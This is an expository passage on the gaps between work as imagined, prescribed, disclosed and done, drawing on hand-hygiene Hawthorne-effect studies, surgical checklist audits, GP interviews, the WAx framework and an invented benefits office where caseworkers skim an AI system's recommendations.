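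Watching people work seems to avoid many of these problems. In hospitals, direct observation by trained observers is still widely regarded as the "gold standard" for checking whether staff clean their hands, according to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a review by an expert task force. Unlike other methods, it covers all five kinds of occasion when staff should clean their hands, such as before touching a patient. Its main weakness is the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them. Specialists had long assumed that this effect inflated hospitals' figures, but Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) noted in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* that few data supported this assumption.

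In a retrospective study covering eight months, Srigley and colleagues examined whether staff on two organ transplant wards in an academic acute care hospital cleaned their hands more often when auditors were present. They used existing records from an electronic location system, which logged the time of each hand hygiene event whether or not an auditor was there. They found that the rate of events in hallways within an auditor's sight was about three times as high as when no auditor was visible.

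Auditors tending to visit at busy times could produce such a difference, but this is less likely because the increase came after they arrived and appeared to be confined to the areas where staff could see them. A busy afternoon would presumably have raised the rate in other parts of the ward too. The researchers concluded that the result casts doubt on the accuracy of hospitals' published compliance rates.

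The threefold difference is in the number of hand-cleaning events, not in compliance, which is the share of required occasions on which staff clean their hands. Compliance may not have tripled, because some staff may clean their hands unnecessarily when an auditor is watching. The study also covered only two wards of one hospital.

Other researchers have since found the effect elsewhere. Healio's *'Hawthorne effect' sways hand hygiene compliance* (2015) describes a study by Stefan Hagel of Jena University Hospital and colleagues in a 24-bed intensive care unit, where 70 electronic dispensers recorded every use while a trained medical student made observations. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, compared open with covert observation, another way to estimate the effect.

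The size of the effect varies. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that it was temporary, weakened with distance from the auditor, and varied considerably with the time and place of the audit. A hospital therefore cannot correct its figures simply by dividing them by three. The task force's review names three conditions that influence the effect: many opportunities to observe, low initial compliance, and a task that is easy to comply with.

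Opening every file would be an easy task of this kind. If the manager watched for half an hour, the caseworkers could open each file and read it properly, and the manager would see the work as imagined. They could not keep this up for a whole day without the queue growing. So when careful work takes time that people do not have, they find it harder to keep up a temporary effort through a long observation than through a short one.

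### Whether work-as-done is an empty category

Someone might object that if people only ever have proxies for work-as-done, then nobody can know it, and Shorrock's scheme would lose nothing by leaving it out.

Researchers disagree about how much anyone can know of work-as-done. Thompson and colleagues write that observations and organisational documents "directly capture what occurred in practice". The hand hygiene studies count against this view, because what observers recorded on those wards happened partly because they were there. Shorrock says that we can never fully understand work-as-done in a complex situation and can only construct an understanding. Patriarca and colleagues take a middle position, believing that a system's operations cannot be observed in full but that people, sensors or software can reach a reasonable estimate of them.

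The middle position is the most plausible, but it needs a way to tell a reasonable estimate from a poor one without a complete record to compare them with. One way is to compare proxies that are liable to different errors. A human auditor affects how staff behave but can see why they ought to clean their hands, whereas a dispenser does not make staff self-conscious in the same way but cannot record why anyone used it. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study with Wi-Fi-enabled dispensers in intensive care, had to base its figures on a "standard patient", although actual workloads varied widely.

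*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* can be used to test this reply. The researchers installed electronic systems in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. These systems also detected when staff should have cleaned their hands, so they could produce a compliance rate. In the first phase, human observers recorded 56.3% compliance and the electronic system 51.0%. In the second phase, when both monitored the rooms at the same time, the figures were 64.7% and 70.6%. An enhanced version of the system then ran around the clock, and when no human observer was present it recorded compliance on 10,642 of 26,421 occasions (40.3%).

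Suppose the hospital had claimed that staff in these rooms generally cleaned their hands on about 65% of occasions. For that to be true, they would have had to clean them on about 17,100 of the 26,421 occasions, and the enhanced system would have had to miss some 6,450 of those, well over a third. When people and sensors monitored the same rooms together, their results differed by only about six percentage points. The system that ran unattended was a different version and also covered nights, when the work may differ, so its figure of 40.3% may not be exact. But even without the true figure, the claim of 65% looks badly wrong.

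The objection therefore fails for work of this kind. People can be wrong about work-as-done, and others can show that they are, which would make no sense if the term referred to nothing. In the invented office, simple arithmetic ruled out the possibility that every case got eight minutes.

This reply works only if the proxies' errors are independent, and in many organisations they are not. The team leader's figure of 100% and a log of completed reviews would agree perfectly if both came from clicks on the same button. Cleaning one's hands is also visible and leaves an electronic trace, whereas weighing up a file is mostly invisible and leaves little trace. A log showing that a long file was open for four seconds rules out the claim "I read it", but a log showing 126 seconds cannot confirm it. For mental work, comparing proxies can often rule out an account of what happened without establishing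 which of the remaining accounts is right.

### The WAx framework

To compare proxies in this way, people need to know where each one came from and who handled it. Patriarca and colleagues, a group of Italian engineers and computer scientists, built the "Work-As-x" framework around this question. It treats most varieties of work as pieces of knowledge that some agent (a person, team, organisation or machine) holds and may pass on.

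The framework has three levels. The bottom level is the work itself. The middle level is the knowledge of the people and machines inside the system, at both the sharp end and the blunt end. The top level is the knowledge of an analyst, such as a safety or compliance auditor, who studies the system. The framework uses six varieties of work: imagined, prescribed, done, disclosed, observed, and a new one, *work-as-normative*, which covers laws and standards from outside the organisation. Combining these with the agents who hold them gives 13 items, including the manager's idea of casework, the caseworkers' idea of it, and the analyst's idea of what the manager imagines.

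Knowledge changes form as it passes between agents. Patriarca and colleagues adapt a model from management research by Nonaka and colleagues, which describes how tacit knowledge becomes explicit and the reverse. The office's 100% figure could come about in five of their steps:

1. A caseworker turns her idea of the job into action by glancing at a file and pressing the button (*reification*).
2. She forms an idea of what she has just done (*conceptualisation*).
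3. She tells the team leader that she has reviewed her files (*externalisation*).
4. The team leader merges five such statements into one report (*combination*).
5. The manager reads the report and takes it in as a picture of the work (*internalisation*).

Information can disappear at every step, and by the fifth, the manager has a percentage that holds no record of the glance. Some losses are accidental, and the paper compares these to the energy that every physical process dissipates. Others are deliberate, for example when someone hides a part of the process that breaks a rule.

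Analysts' questions also influence what people tell them, and their existing ideas influence what they notice when they watch people work.

Patriarca and colleagues apply the same terms to machines. What the programmer specifies is work-as-prescribed, what the machine does is work-as-done, and its logs are work-as-disclosed. The computation between the specification and the action takes the place of work-as-imagined. They call it the "software mental model", though this stretches the meaning of "mental". They include this stage because a machine may act differently from what its instructions would lead people to expect when inputs combine in ways the programmer did not provide for. To learn much from the logs, an analyst has to request the right one, just as they would have to ask a person the right question.

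One of their worked examples concerns drone traffic over a city. An automatic system decides which flights to refuse take-off clearance, and a human operator monitors these decisions and can overrule them for individual drones. In the framework, the automatic system is at the blunt end and its decisions are disclosures to the operator. The operator is at the sharp end, and the final decision is the work-as-done. If one operator checked every refusal and agreed with it, and another accepted every refusal unread, the final decisions would be identical. The framework attributes the difference to the operator's tacit knowledge but provides no way to measure it.

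The framework is best understood as a vocabulary with worked examples. Six researchers developed it from published literature and group discussions, then sought criticism from colleagues and at workshops. That process can expose confused concepts, but it cannot show that using the framework would help an organisation understand its work better.

The authors' example of a ceramics factory shows where the vocabulary is useful. Managers want a robot to take over the surface finishing of delicate products, so they send someone to watch the workers and then write the program. This person begins as an analyst and becomes a blunt-end operator, whose picture of the work turns into the robot's instructions. Anything the programmer misunderstood while watching will pass into the robot's behaviour. The authors therefore insist that the observation happen before the managers move the workers to other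 jobs, because knowledge the workers have not passed on by then may be lost for good.

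## Work as disclosed, and how far it departs from practice

The managers of the ceramics factory could also have asked the workers to explain how they finish a surface. Organisations learn about much of their work this way because asking takes less effort than watching. Shorrock defines work-as-disclosed as what we say or write about work and how we say or write it, casually or formally. In the invented office, a caseworker's remark at lunch that nobody could read all those files and the team leader's Friday report of 100% are both disclosures. They may describe the same week, but the manager usually receives only the report.

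### People who describe work they do not do

Shorrock's definition explicitly includes accounts by people who do not do the work, regardless of how much they know about it. Suppose the team leader tells the manager that staff reviewed every recommendation. The manager writes to the director that experienced staff check every decision, and the director assures a tenants' association that no applicant loses support without careful human consideration. None of the three opened a file that week, and each statement is stronger than the one before, but all three speakers may believe what they say.

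*Reflection on the varieties of human work* defines work as disclosed more narrowly, as what the people doing the work are prepared to tell others about how they do it. This is closer to ordinary usage, since people can only disclose what they know, and a director who has never seen a file can disclose little more than her own idea of casework. But under the narrower definition, her assurance fits none of the four categories. It is more than an idea, because the tenants' association can read it and rely on it, but it is not a rule. The association also cannot tell from the wording how much she knows. The wider definition is therefore more useful, as long as whoever receives an account asks whether the speaker did the work, watched it or heard about it.

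A person's account of work can also be less accurate than their beliefs about it. The manager may write that the caseworkers check every decision while privately suspecting that they skim most files. If the suspicion is right, the manager's work-as-imagined is closer to practice than their work-as-disclosed.

### Lies, tacit knowledge and automatic records

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Some disclosures are lies, but many misleading ones are not. Two examples are the team leader's figure of 100% and the report of an anaesthetist who wrongly believes he gave a patient the recommended amount of air. An investigator who treats every gap between account and practice as dishonesty would misjudge both people.

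Even a willing and honest speaker's account leaves out tacit knowledge, such as a blacksmith's sense of how much to adjust each stroke. A demonstration might reveal some of it.

Automatic measurement differs from disclosure because nobody decides at the time what to report. Even if a log can also count as a machine's disclosure, it is useful to keep the two apart because they go wrong for different reasons. A person may leave out a shortcut for fear of a reprimand, while software may count the wrong thing very precisely. Once someone writes about the log, the two are mixed. If the team leader reports the 1,000 completed cases as "careful reviews", the number comes from measurement, but the word "careful" is the team leader's disclosure.

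### Four borderline cases

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a surgical safety checklist in 2009. Surgical teams go through it in three parts: the *Sign-in* before anaesthesia, the *Time-out* before the first incision and the *Sign-out* at the end of the operation. A blank copy is work-as-prescribed. A nurse who ticks the items is reporting that the team did them, so a ticked copy is work-as-disclosed. Ticking the items is also a small task itself, which staff can do item by item or all at once afterwards.

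A checklist form can disclose different things depending on how someone reads it. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, counted a team as compliant if the form was in the patient's chart, and the form as complete if every item was checked. Average compliance was 93%, but completeness was 22%. A manager could therefore truthfully report either that teams nearly always use the checklist or that they seldom complete it. Neither figure shows what happened in the operating room, since a team can tick an item without doing it or do it without ticking it.

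On Friday, a caseworker enters 35 hours of "case review" on her timesheet. The total is correct, but the form has no code for telephoning applicants or helping a colleague, so she has counted those hours as review too. This record is work-as-disclosed, and it depends on her memory of the week. If software filled in the hours from her log-in times, they would be work-as-measured. If she then signed the timesheet, they would become work-as-disclosed again, because she would be vouching for them.

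A confidential incident report is still work as disclosed, because it is someone's account of what happened. Confidentiality removes only one reason for leaving things out. The reporter must also have noticed the event, regarded it as an incident and found time to write it down. A collection of such reports can describe hazards that no manager had imagined, but it cannot show how often they occur, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

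The staff who assured the laser protection supervisor that they followed every rule were describing the policy. Staff are likely to do this when asked a question such as "Do you follow the policy?" An inspector who asks what happened the last time someone used the laser will probably hear more about the work, but the answer is still work-as-disclosed. If the inspector asks a nurse to demonstrate the steps, the result is better classed as work-as-simulated, because no patient is being treated. *Reflection on the varieties of human work* advises people in oversight roles to treat visits, observation and discussions with staff as giving only a partial and limited picture.

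### Why accounts fall short

Shorrock gives three reasons why work-as-disclosed tends to differ from work-as-done: people may lack knowledge of the work, find it hard to explain, or fear the consequences of disclosing it. Speakers also simplify for their listeners, and some benefit from giving a favourable account.

Lack of knowledge is the obvious explanation for the director's assurance to the tenants. The consultant anaesthetist Alastair Williamson describes a larger case in HindSight. In January 2009, a national patient safety alert required organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS) to introduce the WHO checklist by February 2010 and complete it for every surgical patient. All of them introduced it. Williamson writes that people at the blunt end assume that teams complete it for every patient, but its use varies between organisations, teams and individuals and can decline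 into token box-ticking. A manager who reports full use to a superior may be sincerely passing on this assumption.

Someone who knows the work well may still be unable to explain it to a particular listener. Shorrock gives technical details as an example of what is hard to communicate. A caseworker might notice that a tenancy agreement and a benefit letter define "household" differently. To explain to a visiting director why that matters, she would first have to explain both sets of rules, and the director may have only ten minutes.

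People often simplify accounts of their work out of courtesy or because the listener asked them to. Thompson and colleagues point out that an employee might report a day's work as a list of completed tasks. The list leaves out how the employee did them, what else the employee had to attend to and how the work varies from day to day. The office's Friday report has one field for a percentage, so the team leader could not use it to show which files someone read and which someone only glanced at, even if the manager would welcome the information.

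People may leave out something they could easily explain because they fear the consequences. Guidelines require staff to prepare an intravenous injection immediately before giving it. An anonymous pharmacist writes in HindSight that when there are too few staff, they may prepare doses in advance to save time, or keep an unused dose for later instead of throwing it away. Shorrock uses such injections to illustrate the "Taboo" archetype, in which people do something they do not disclose.

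People may also fear the consequences for someone else. An anonymous anaesthetist describes the form that tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart stops. Some clinicians believe that colleagues read it as an order not to treat the patient at all, so some patients whom resuscitation would not help never receive the form. When their hearts stop, staff subject them to aggressive and futile treatment. The example shows that people who expect readers to misuse a document may decide not to write it, even when they have nothing to hide about their own conduct. The form is not a pure case of disclosure, however, because it is partly an instruction.

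Gain is the opposite incentive. According to *Reflection on the varieties of human work*, people under scrutiny inevitably say what they think will make them look best. Money can strengthen that tendency. The general practitioner (GP) Margaret McCartney recalls that the British government, relying on poor data, decided that doctors were missing cases of dementia and offered GPs £55 for each new diagnosis. It also set screening targets and published practices' results online to shame those that supposedly diagnosed too few.

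McCartney objects that the scheme set doctors a harmful task, not that they invented diagnoses. The national screening committee, she points out, had said for years that such screening was ineffective and caused misdiagnosis. If a practice screened its patients and reported the results correctly, its disclosed work would have matched its actual work, but by her argument the work itself would have been worse. Rewarding people for what they report can therefore change what they do as well as what they report. An honest report of a harmful activity is still useful, because it lets others see the incentive's effects.

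### Surgical checklists on paper and on video

Surgical checklists are a convenient test of how far accounts depart from practice, because teams are supposed to carry out each item aloud or in plain sight, and hospitals keep records that researchers can compare with what they see. *Implementing a surgical checklist: more than checking a box* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found that teams at a specialist children's hospital adhered poorly to individual items, and attributed this to how the hospital had introduced the checklist and made it known to staff. A later study that Levy co-wrote, *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014), found that a combination of measures raised adherence. That result fits the explanation that poor implementation was to blame, and shows that low adherence was not simply a fixed trait of surgical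 teams.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compares patients' electronic records with video of 45 planned gynaecological operations, all performed between August and October 2021 in one operating room with a video recording system called the OR Black Box. On average, the records showed 89% of checklist items as completed (95% confidence interval 84% to 94%), while the video showed 47% (43% to 50%).

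If the two percentages refer to the same items, staff recorded at least 42 items in every hundred as completed that the researchers did not see them complete. That is nearly half of the items recorded as done. The number could be higher, because staff may also have completed some items without recording them.

Staff may have carried out some of the items missing from the video. A nurse may have checked a patient's allergies in the corridor, or an anaesthetist may have read the answer from a chart without speaking. This could explain part of the difference. But the checklist exists to improve communication within the team, so a silent check achieves only part of its purpose, and a record that marks the item as complete doesn't show that the communication was missing. The study also covers 45 planned operations in a single room, so its percentages should not be applied to surgery in general.

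Colorado hospitals reported that using surgical safety checklists was standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated that use was inconsistent. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained team members at ten hospitals therefore watched operations and recorded compliance with each part of the checklist. Their 854 observations, 24 to 106 per hospital, showed that compliance was incomplete and differed between surgical specialties.

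"Standard practice" can mean that the hospital requires the checklist, which is work-as-prescribed, or that teams routinely carry it out. A hospital with a written policy could honestly mean the first while the public understood the second. The Colorado observations also reached the researchers as reports, since the hospitals submitted them as participants in a quality improvement project. Even observation therefore involves some disclosure, though an observer has less to lose from a bad result than a team reporting on itself.

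Researchers have to choose between detail and scale. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) used self-reported data from 12 hospitals with 15 sites. Each hospital recorded, for at least 200 operations, whether staff had applied each of the checklist's three parts. The total was at least 2,400 operations, more than fifty times as many as in the video study. But these records don't show how much of each part staff completed, and the video study shows that teams can apply a part and still leave out much of it.

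Other methods fall between these two. Salgado, Barber and Danic made secure audio recordings of teams going through the checklist and scored how fully they carried it out. They argue that judging a checklist's effectiveness requires an accurate assessment of its use, preferably by direct observation. Audio suits a procedure that consists largely of questions and answers, but it cannot show whether anyone looked up from what they were doing. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) combined interviews with on-site observation at the University Hospital of Basel two years after the checklist was introduced. This design can show both what staff mean when they say they have done the Sign-out and whether they do it.

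The difference between a used and a completed checklist may matter to patients. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites research by van Klei and colleagues on deaths around the time of surgery. When teams had completed the checklist, the odds ratio was 0.44, so the odds of death were less than half those in the comparison group. When the checklist was incomplete, the ratio was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.52, so there was no clear difference. These figures do not prove that completing the list saved lives, because a team struggling with a very sick patient may be less likely to finish the list and more likely to lose the patient. But a hospital that records only whether the form is in the chart cannot investigate the question, because it counts complete and incomplete checklists together.

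### Where account and practice agree

The video study also found agreement. The teams scored 100% for compliance on both the Sign-in and the Time-out, so a report that teams in this room always carried out these two parts would have been accurate. They scored 80% on the Sign-out.

Other hospitals show a similar pattern at the end of surgery. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%. It also cites a study of British hospitals in which teams completed the Sign-out less often than the other parts. It suggests that timing explains the difference. The Time-out comes before the first incision, which the whole team is waiting for. The Sign-out is due "before the surgeons leave" the operating room, which does not tie it to a specific event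 in the patient's treatment. By the time somebody remembers it, a surgeon may already have gone.

An account is therefore more likely to be right if the next stage of the work cannot properly begin until the reported step has happened, and if several people would notice that it was missing. Modest claims are also more likely to be right. "We held a Time-out" requires only that the team began one, while "We went through every item" requires that they completed the checklist, and the video study found that teams completed fewer than half of the items on average. In the same operations, an average of 76% of the people in the room paused for the checklist (range 45% to 94%), so someone could truthfully report a Time-out during which a quarter of the team carried on working.

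The same conditions apply in the invented office. A letter cannot go out until a caseworker has pressed the button, so the claim that someone pressed it for every letter is probably correct. But the letter can go out even if she has not compared the payslips with the bank statement, and nobody else would notice. An honest report can therefore be very reliable about whether she pressed the button and still reveal almost nothing about whether she compared the documents.

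### Extra work that nobody reports

People also leave out work that would reflect well on them. Sinnott, Georgiadis and Dixon-Woods (2020), in *Operational failures and how they influence the work of GPs*, interviewed 21 GPs from the east of England between February and July 2018 about *operational failures*, meaning inadequacies or errors in the information, supplies or equipment needed for patient care. The GPs described many, including hospital letters that never arrived, twelve-page discharge summaries that buried the important point, lost electronic prescriptions, frozen computers and missing thermometers. One GP drove to a patient's house because a receptionist had not recorded that the patient was now in a nursing home.

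The GPs usually repaired these failures themselves by telephoning consultants, chasing test results and reissuing prescriptions. Sinnott and colleagues call this *compensatory labour*, the work of closing the gap between what a patient needs and what the system has supplied. Each repair was usually small, but together they took up a good deal of time in already full days. Sinnott and colleagues did not measure that time, but they cite hospital research in which operational failures could take up 9% of a healthcare professional's working day, or about 38 minutes of a seven-hour day.

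Only a small minority of the GPs reported such failures to anyone who could correct them at their source, such as the officers who handle relations between GPs and hospitals. Fixing the problem was quicker than reporting it, and some expected nothing to come of a report. One GP who did write to the hospital said that "they just fob you off". Fear hardly appears among the GPs' reasons for not reporting. Practices held regular meetings about significant safety events, but a missing letter that a doctor chased in time did not qualify. Another GP explained that a significant event is usually big and must have caused the patient some harm.

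These GPs knew about the problem, could describe it and often had a legitimate grievance. They did not report it because reporting took time and seemed to bring nothing in return. People who think of incomplete disclosure mainly as concealment can easily overlook this reason.

The GPs' silence helped the failures to continue. A hospital that receives few complaints about its poor discharge letters may reasonably imagine that they are adequate, and has little reason to change them. Sinnott and colleagues conclude that compensatory labour may be counterproductive in the longer term, because it hides both the failures and the opportunities to correct them from the wider system. Sending a problem back to the hospital might have helped future patients, but the GPs had a reason not to, because the patient in the room would have waited longer.

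In the invented office, a caseworker might notice a missing payslip and telephone the applicant instead of accepting the recommended refusal. She has done better work than the procedure requires, but it appears in the Friday report as one reviewed case like any other. If the manager later decides that four caseworkers would be enough because the reported figure has stayed at 100%, calls like this will probably be the first work to disappear, and the figure could still stay at 100%.

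Sinnott and colleagues count it as a strength that they examined work-as-done, but their study relies on work as disclosed, because they interviewed the GPs, for a median of 29 minutes, and did not watch them work. Their method countered several of the usual causes of incomplete accounts. They asked about the most recent clinical session and let the GPs consult their own schedules and patient notes, so the GPs relied less on memory. One of the interviewers was an academic GP, who needed no explanation of technical details. They also promised confidentiality. Overworked doctors still have an interest in making their burden visible, and without observation nobody can tell how much this affected their answers. The interviews are good evidence that such work exists and goes unreported, but weaker evidence of how much there is.

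### Getting fuller accounts

Shorrock's 2020 post on three spaces for work-as-disclosed is meant to help people reduce the gap between what is said about work and what is done, or at least understand why it exists. They need to understand it first, because the remedy depends on the cause. A promise of confidentiality could help a pharmacist who knows exactly when the injection was prepared but is afraid to say so, but it won't help an anaesthetist who needs better measuring equipment to know how much air he is giving.

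If the speaker lacks knowledge, it helps to ask someone closer to the work, soon afterwards and with the documents at hand, as Sinnott and colleagues did. If even the person doing the work cannot perceive the result, only another proxy, such as an instrument reading, will help. If the difficulty is communication, the listener can learn the technical language or ask for a demonstration. Thompson and colleagues recommend combining observation of workers, work diaries and interviews about critical incidents, and expect this to show what happens more clearly than interviews with supervisors or clients. A diary also lets people record the small repairs that they would have forgotten by an annual interview.

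Fear depends on who is listening and what that person can do with the answer. The GPs told researchers about failures that most of them never reported through official channels. They held back more because reporting seemed futile than because they were afraid, but the contrast shows that the same people can give very different accounts to different audiences. *Reflection on the varieties of human work* similarly describes how NHS staff tailor what they say about their activities, depending on whether they are speaking to managers, regulators, commissioners or patient groups. An organisation can therefore learn more by letting somebody without disciplinary power collect the accounts, although that person may have to withhold details that a manager would need to correct a particular case.

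People who have stopped reporting problems because nothing happens need evidence that their reports will lead to action. A hospital that replied to a GP's letter with a corrected discharge template would probably receive more letters. Its count of reported failures would then rise while its service improved, so anyone who judged the hospital by that count would wrongly conclude that its service was getting worse.

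Where people benefit from giving a favourable account, the organisation can stop rewarding self-reported figures, or check them against a proxy those people do not control. It can also ask for something more informative than a percentage. In the office, a former caseworker from another department might sit down with each of the five, open a few of the previous day's files and ask what they did with them. Suppose they turn out to read about 300 files a day in full between them and pass the other 700 after a glance. At six minutes for each full reading and about 25 seconds for each glance, this would fit the 2,100 minutes available. The team leader could put these numbers in the Friday report instead of the 100%. If the manager responds by asking who was responsible for the 700, the team leader will probably go back to reporting 100% the following week.

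## How the four varieties combine

Suppose the caseworkers in the invented office pass 700 files a day after a glance. The procedure does not allow this, the Friday report leaves it out, and the manager does not know about it. Comparing every file with the AI system's recommendation is the opposite case. The manager imagines it happens, the procedure requires it and the report lists it as done, but nobody compares every file. Many other practices fall between these two.

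### Fifteen combinations

Shorrock's 2016 diagram shows the four varieties of work as overlapping areas, so each can be treated as a set. A practice is either in or out of each set, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In one of them, nobody imagines, prescribes, discloses or does the practice. The other fifteen include at least one variety.

Before classifying a practice, an analyst has to decide whose imagination counts. Work-as-imagined includes people's ideas of their own jobs, and a caseworker who glances at a file usually knows that she is doing so. If her own idea counted, nearly everything people do would also be imagined, except what they do without noticing. Two of the definitions in Shorrock's slides avoid this problem by referring to work as imagined "by others".

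Disclosure also needs a named audience, because people may tell a researcher what they would not tell a manager. Each extra person imagining the work, or audience hearing about it, adds a yes-or-no question. With two of each, there would be six questions and 63 combinations. The grid below has fifteen combinations because it includes only what the manager imagines and what staff tell the manager, alongside the work as prescribed and done.

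### The seven archetypes

Shorrock's seven archetypes are recurring patterns of agreement and disagreement between the varieties. In his 2021 slides, he defines five of them by asking the audience to describe a situation of each kind.

In *The Messy Reality*, work-as-done differs from work-as-prescribed. Shorrock's first post in the series is about adjustments, compromises and workarounds that are hard to prescribe or identify, although insiders may come to find them unremarkable. One example on the slides is the use of Mode S during a loss of flight data. Mode S is a radar system in which aircraft reply with data such as their identity.

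*Congruence* means that people do the work as prescribed, whether or not others imagine it that way. Shorrock's example is setting standard pressure. When an aircraft climbs past a certain altitude, the pilots switch the altimeter from the local air pressure to a standard value, so that all aircraft above that altitude measure their height from the same reference. The step is short and hardly varies, and in a two-pilot cockpit each pilot can see whether the other has done it.

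In *Taboo*, people do something they do not disclose, and that is usually neither prescribed nor imagined by others. Examples in the slides include double shifting, which normally means working two shifts in a row, and preparing intravenous injections too early.

*Ignorance and Fantasy* covers work that others imagine but that people do not do. In one clear case, radiology managers refused to believe that anaesthetists were signing the surgeons' request forms.

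*Defunct* covers work that is prescribed but not done, as with the laser safety rules that no longer suited local practice. It can resemble The Messy Reality, which covers work that is done but not prescribed. A policy that nobody opens is defunct even if nobody has invented a workaround. A caseworker's unprescribed calls to applicants about missing payslips are part of The Messy Reality even if she also follows every rule.

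*P.R. and Subterfuge* appears on the slides without a definition. Given the other definitions, it most plausibly means work that people disclose but do not do. The name refers to both publicity and deceit, so it can fit an honest but careless report as well as a lie. The last archetype, *Projection*, concerns future work, so it does not fit in the grid.

| Imagined | Prescribed | Disclosed | Done | Archetypes | Example in the office |
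|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | Congruence | Pressing the button before a letter goes out |
| yes | yes | no | yes | Congruence, possibly Taboo | Taking the full eight minutes over a hard file, and keeping quiet because it delays the queue |
| yes | no | yes | yes | The Messy Reality | Telephoning applicants about missing payslips, with the manager's knowledge |
| no | yes | yes | yes | Congruence | Logging calls as required, in a column that the manager never reads |
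| yes | no | no | yes | The Messy Reality, possibly Taboo | Skimming approvals, which the manager suspects and nobody mentions |
| no | yes | no | yes | Congruence, possibly Taboo | Keeping up an old check that the manager has forgotten |
| no | no | yes | yes | The Messy Reality | Skimming approvals, which staff admit and the manager refuses to believe |
| no | no | no | yes | The Messy Reality, Taboo | Skimming approvals without anyone else knowing |
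| yes | yes | yes | no | Ignorance and Fantasy, Defunct, P.R. and Subterfuge | Comparing every file with the recommendation |
| yes | yes | no | no | Ignorance and Fantasy, Defunct | A monthly meeting on difficult cases that has lapsed without the manager noticing |
| yes | no | yes | no | Ignorance and Fantasy, P.R. and Subterfuge | Asking a senior colleague about every contradictory file, as staff claim to do |
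| no | yes | yes | no | Defunct, P.R. and Subterfuge | Ticking a box for a required check that nobody does and the manager has never heard of |
| yes | no | no | no | Ignorance and Fantasy | Discussing hard cases over lunch, as the manager supposes |
| no | yes | no | no | Defunct | Printing a paper copy under a forgotten rule |
| no | no | yes | no | P.R. and Subterfuge | Rereading refusals the next morning, which a caseworker claims and the manager does not believe |

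All fifteen combinations have at least one name, though the last row would have none without the inferred meaning of P.R. and Subterfuge. Most combinations share their names with others, because each definition fixes the answers to only two of the four questions and so covers four rows. Congruence, for example, covers both an open routine that everyone knows about and a required check that someone carries out without telling anyone.

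"Possibly Taboo" marks rows where people do not disclose the work but the manager imagines it or the procedure requires it. Shorrock's definition allows for these cases because it describes taboo work as only *usually* neither imagined nor prescribed. The grid also records whether people disclose something, but not why. A caseworker may not mention that she still does the old check because she fears ridicule or because nobody has ever asked, and only the first reason would make it a taboo in the ordinary sense.

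Projection does not fit because the work-as-done column requires a yes or a no, and future work has not happened yet. In HindSight, the anaesthetist Emma Plunkett gives the example of software that estimates how long an operation will take. It uses the average time of similar past cases and ignores the individual patient, surgeon and anaesthetist. Some operations will inevitably take longer than the average, but staff may feel they have failed when this happens. An analyst can place the estimate in the grid only after the operation, when there is work to compare it with. Even then, if the operation overran, calling the estimate Ignorance and Fantasy would mean judging a forecast as if it had been a description.

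### The "Stop Before You Block" check

An anaesthetist can numb an arm or a leg with a *nerve block*, an injection of local anaesthetic near the nerves that supply it. Occasionally the anaesthetist injects the wrong side of the body. A policy from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust cites an analysis by the Royal College of Anaesthetists that found 67 wrong-site blocks in the 15 months to November 2010. The reports of these cases mentioned distracted anaesthetists, no mark specific to the block, no pause before the anaesthetic, and operating lists that did not match the mark or the consent form. Some wrong-site blocks led to surgery on the wrong site.

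A national campaign, "Stop Before You Block", began in 2011 to prevent wrong-site blocks. *Working out wrong-site blocks* (Moppett and Shorrock, 2018), an editorial in *Anaesthesia*, addressed the same problem. Hospital documents, an official investigation and a survey of anaesthetists provide evidence on the "Stop Before You Block" check as imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done.

The NHS uses the term *Never Events* for serious incidents that should not happen if hospitals follow national guidance. The category reflects how people at a distance imagined the work. It implies that a check works whenever staff carry it out, and that they are always able to do so. *Reflection on the varieties of human work* rejects the assumption that national guidance can eliminate such events. It points out that they still happen regularly, and that many workplace conditions that provoke errors are hard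 to remove.

According to French, Bedforth and Townsley (2020), anaesthetists at Nottingham University Hospitals, the prescribed stop comes immediately before the needle goes in, and the anaesthetist and the assistant must both check the surgical mark and the side of the block. They draw attention to leg blocks, where the surgeon's arrow may not be immediately visible, and to staff who perform blocks less often, such as trainees and locums. The timing matters because if somebody turns the patient over or covers the mark after an earlier check, the anaesthetist may remember confirming the side and still choose the wrong one.

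In a survey published in 2018, about 10% of the anaesthetists who responded admitted doing the check only occasionally or never, and 41% said they did it when the patient arrived in the anaesthetic room or when they prepared the skin, and not later. One of this second group could truthfully tell an inspector "I stop before I block", but the inspector would probably picture a check done later.

These disclosures are fairly credible, since people have little reason to confess falsely to skipping a safety check, and the true share who skip it may well be higher. Wrong-site blocks are weaker evidence about the check, because an anaesthetist can stop, look and still make a mistake. The survey supports only the conclusion that practice took at least three forms: a check at the needle, an earlier check and, often, no check.

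These forms belong in different rows of the grid, so "Stop Before You Block" has no single archetype. A check just before the needle goes in is "Congruence". An earlier check is "The Messy Reality", and also "Taboo" if the anaesthetist mentions it in an anonymous survey but not to the hospital. If nobody stops before inserting the needle but the hospital reports that its staff do, the prescribed check is both "Defunct" and "P.R. and Subterfuge".

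### Rewriting the rule

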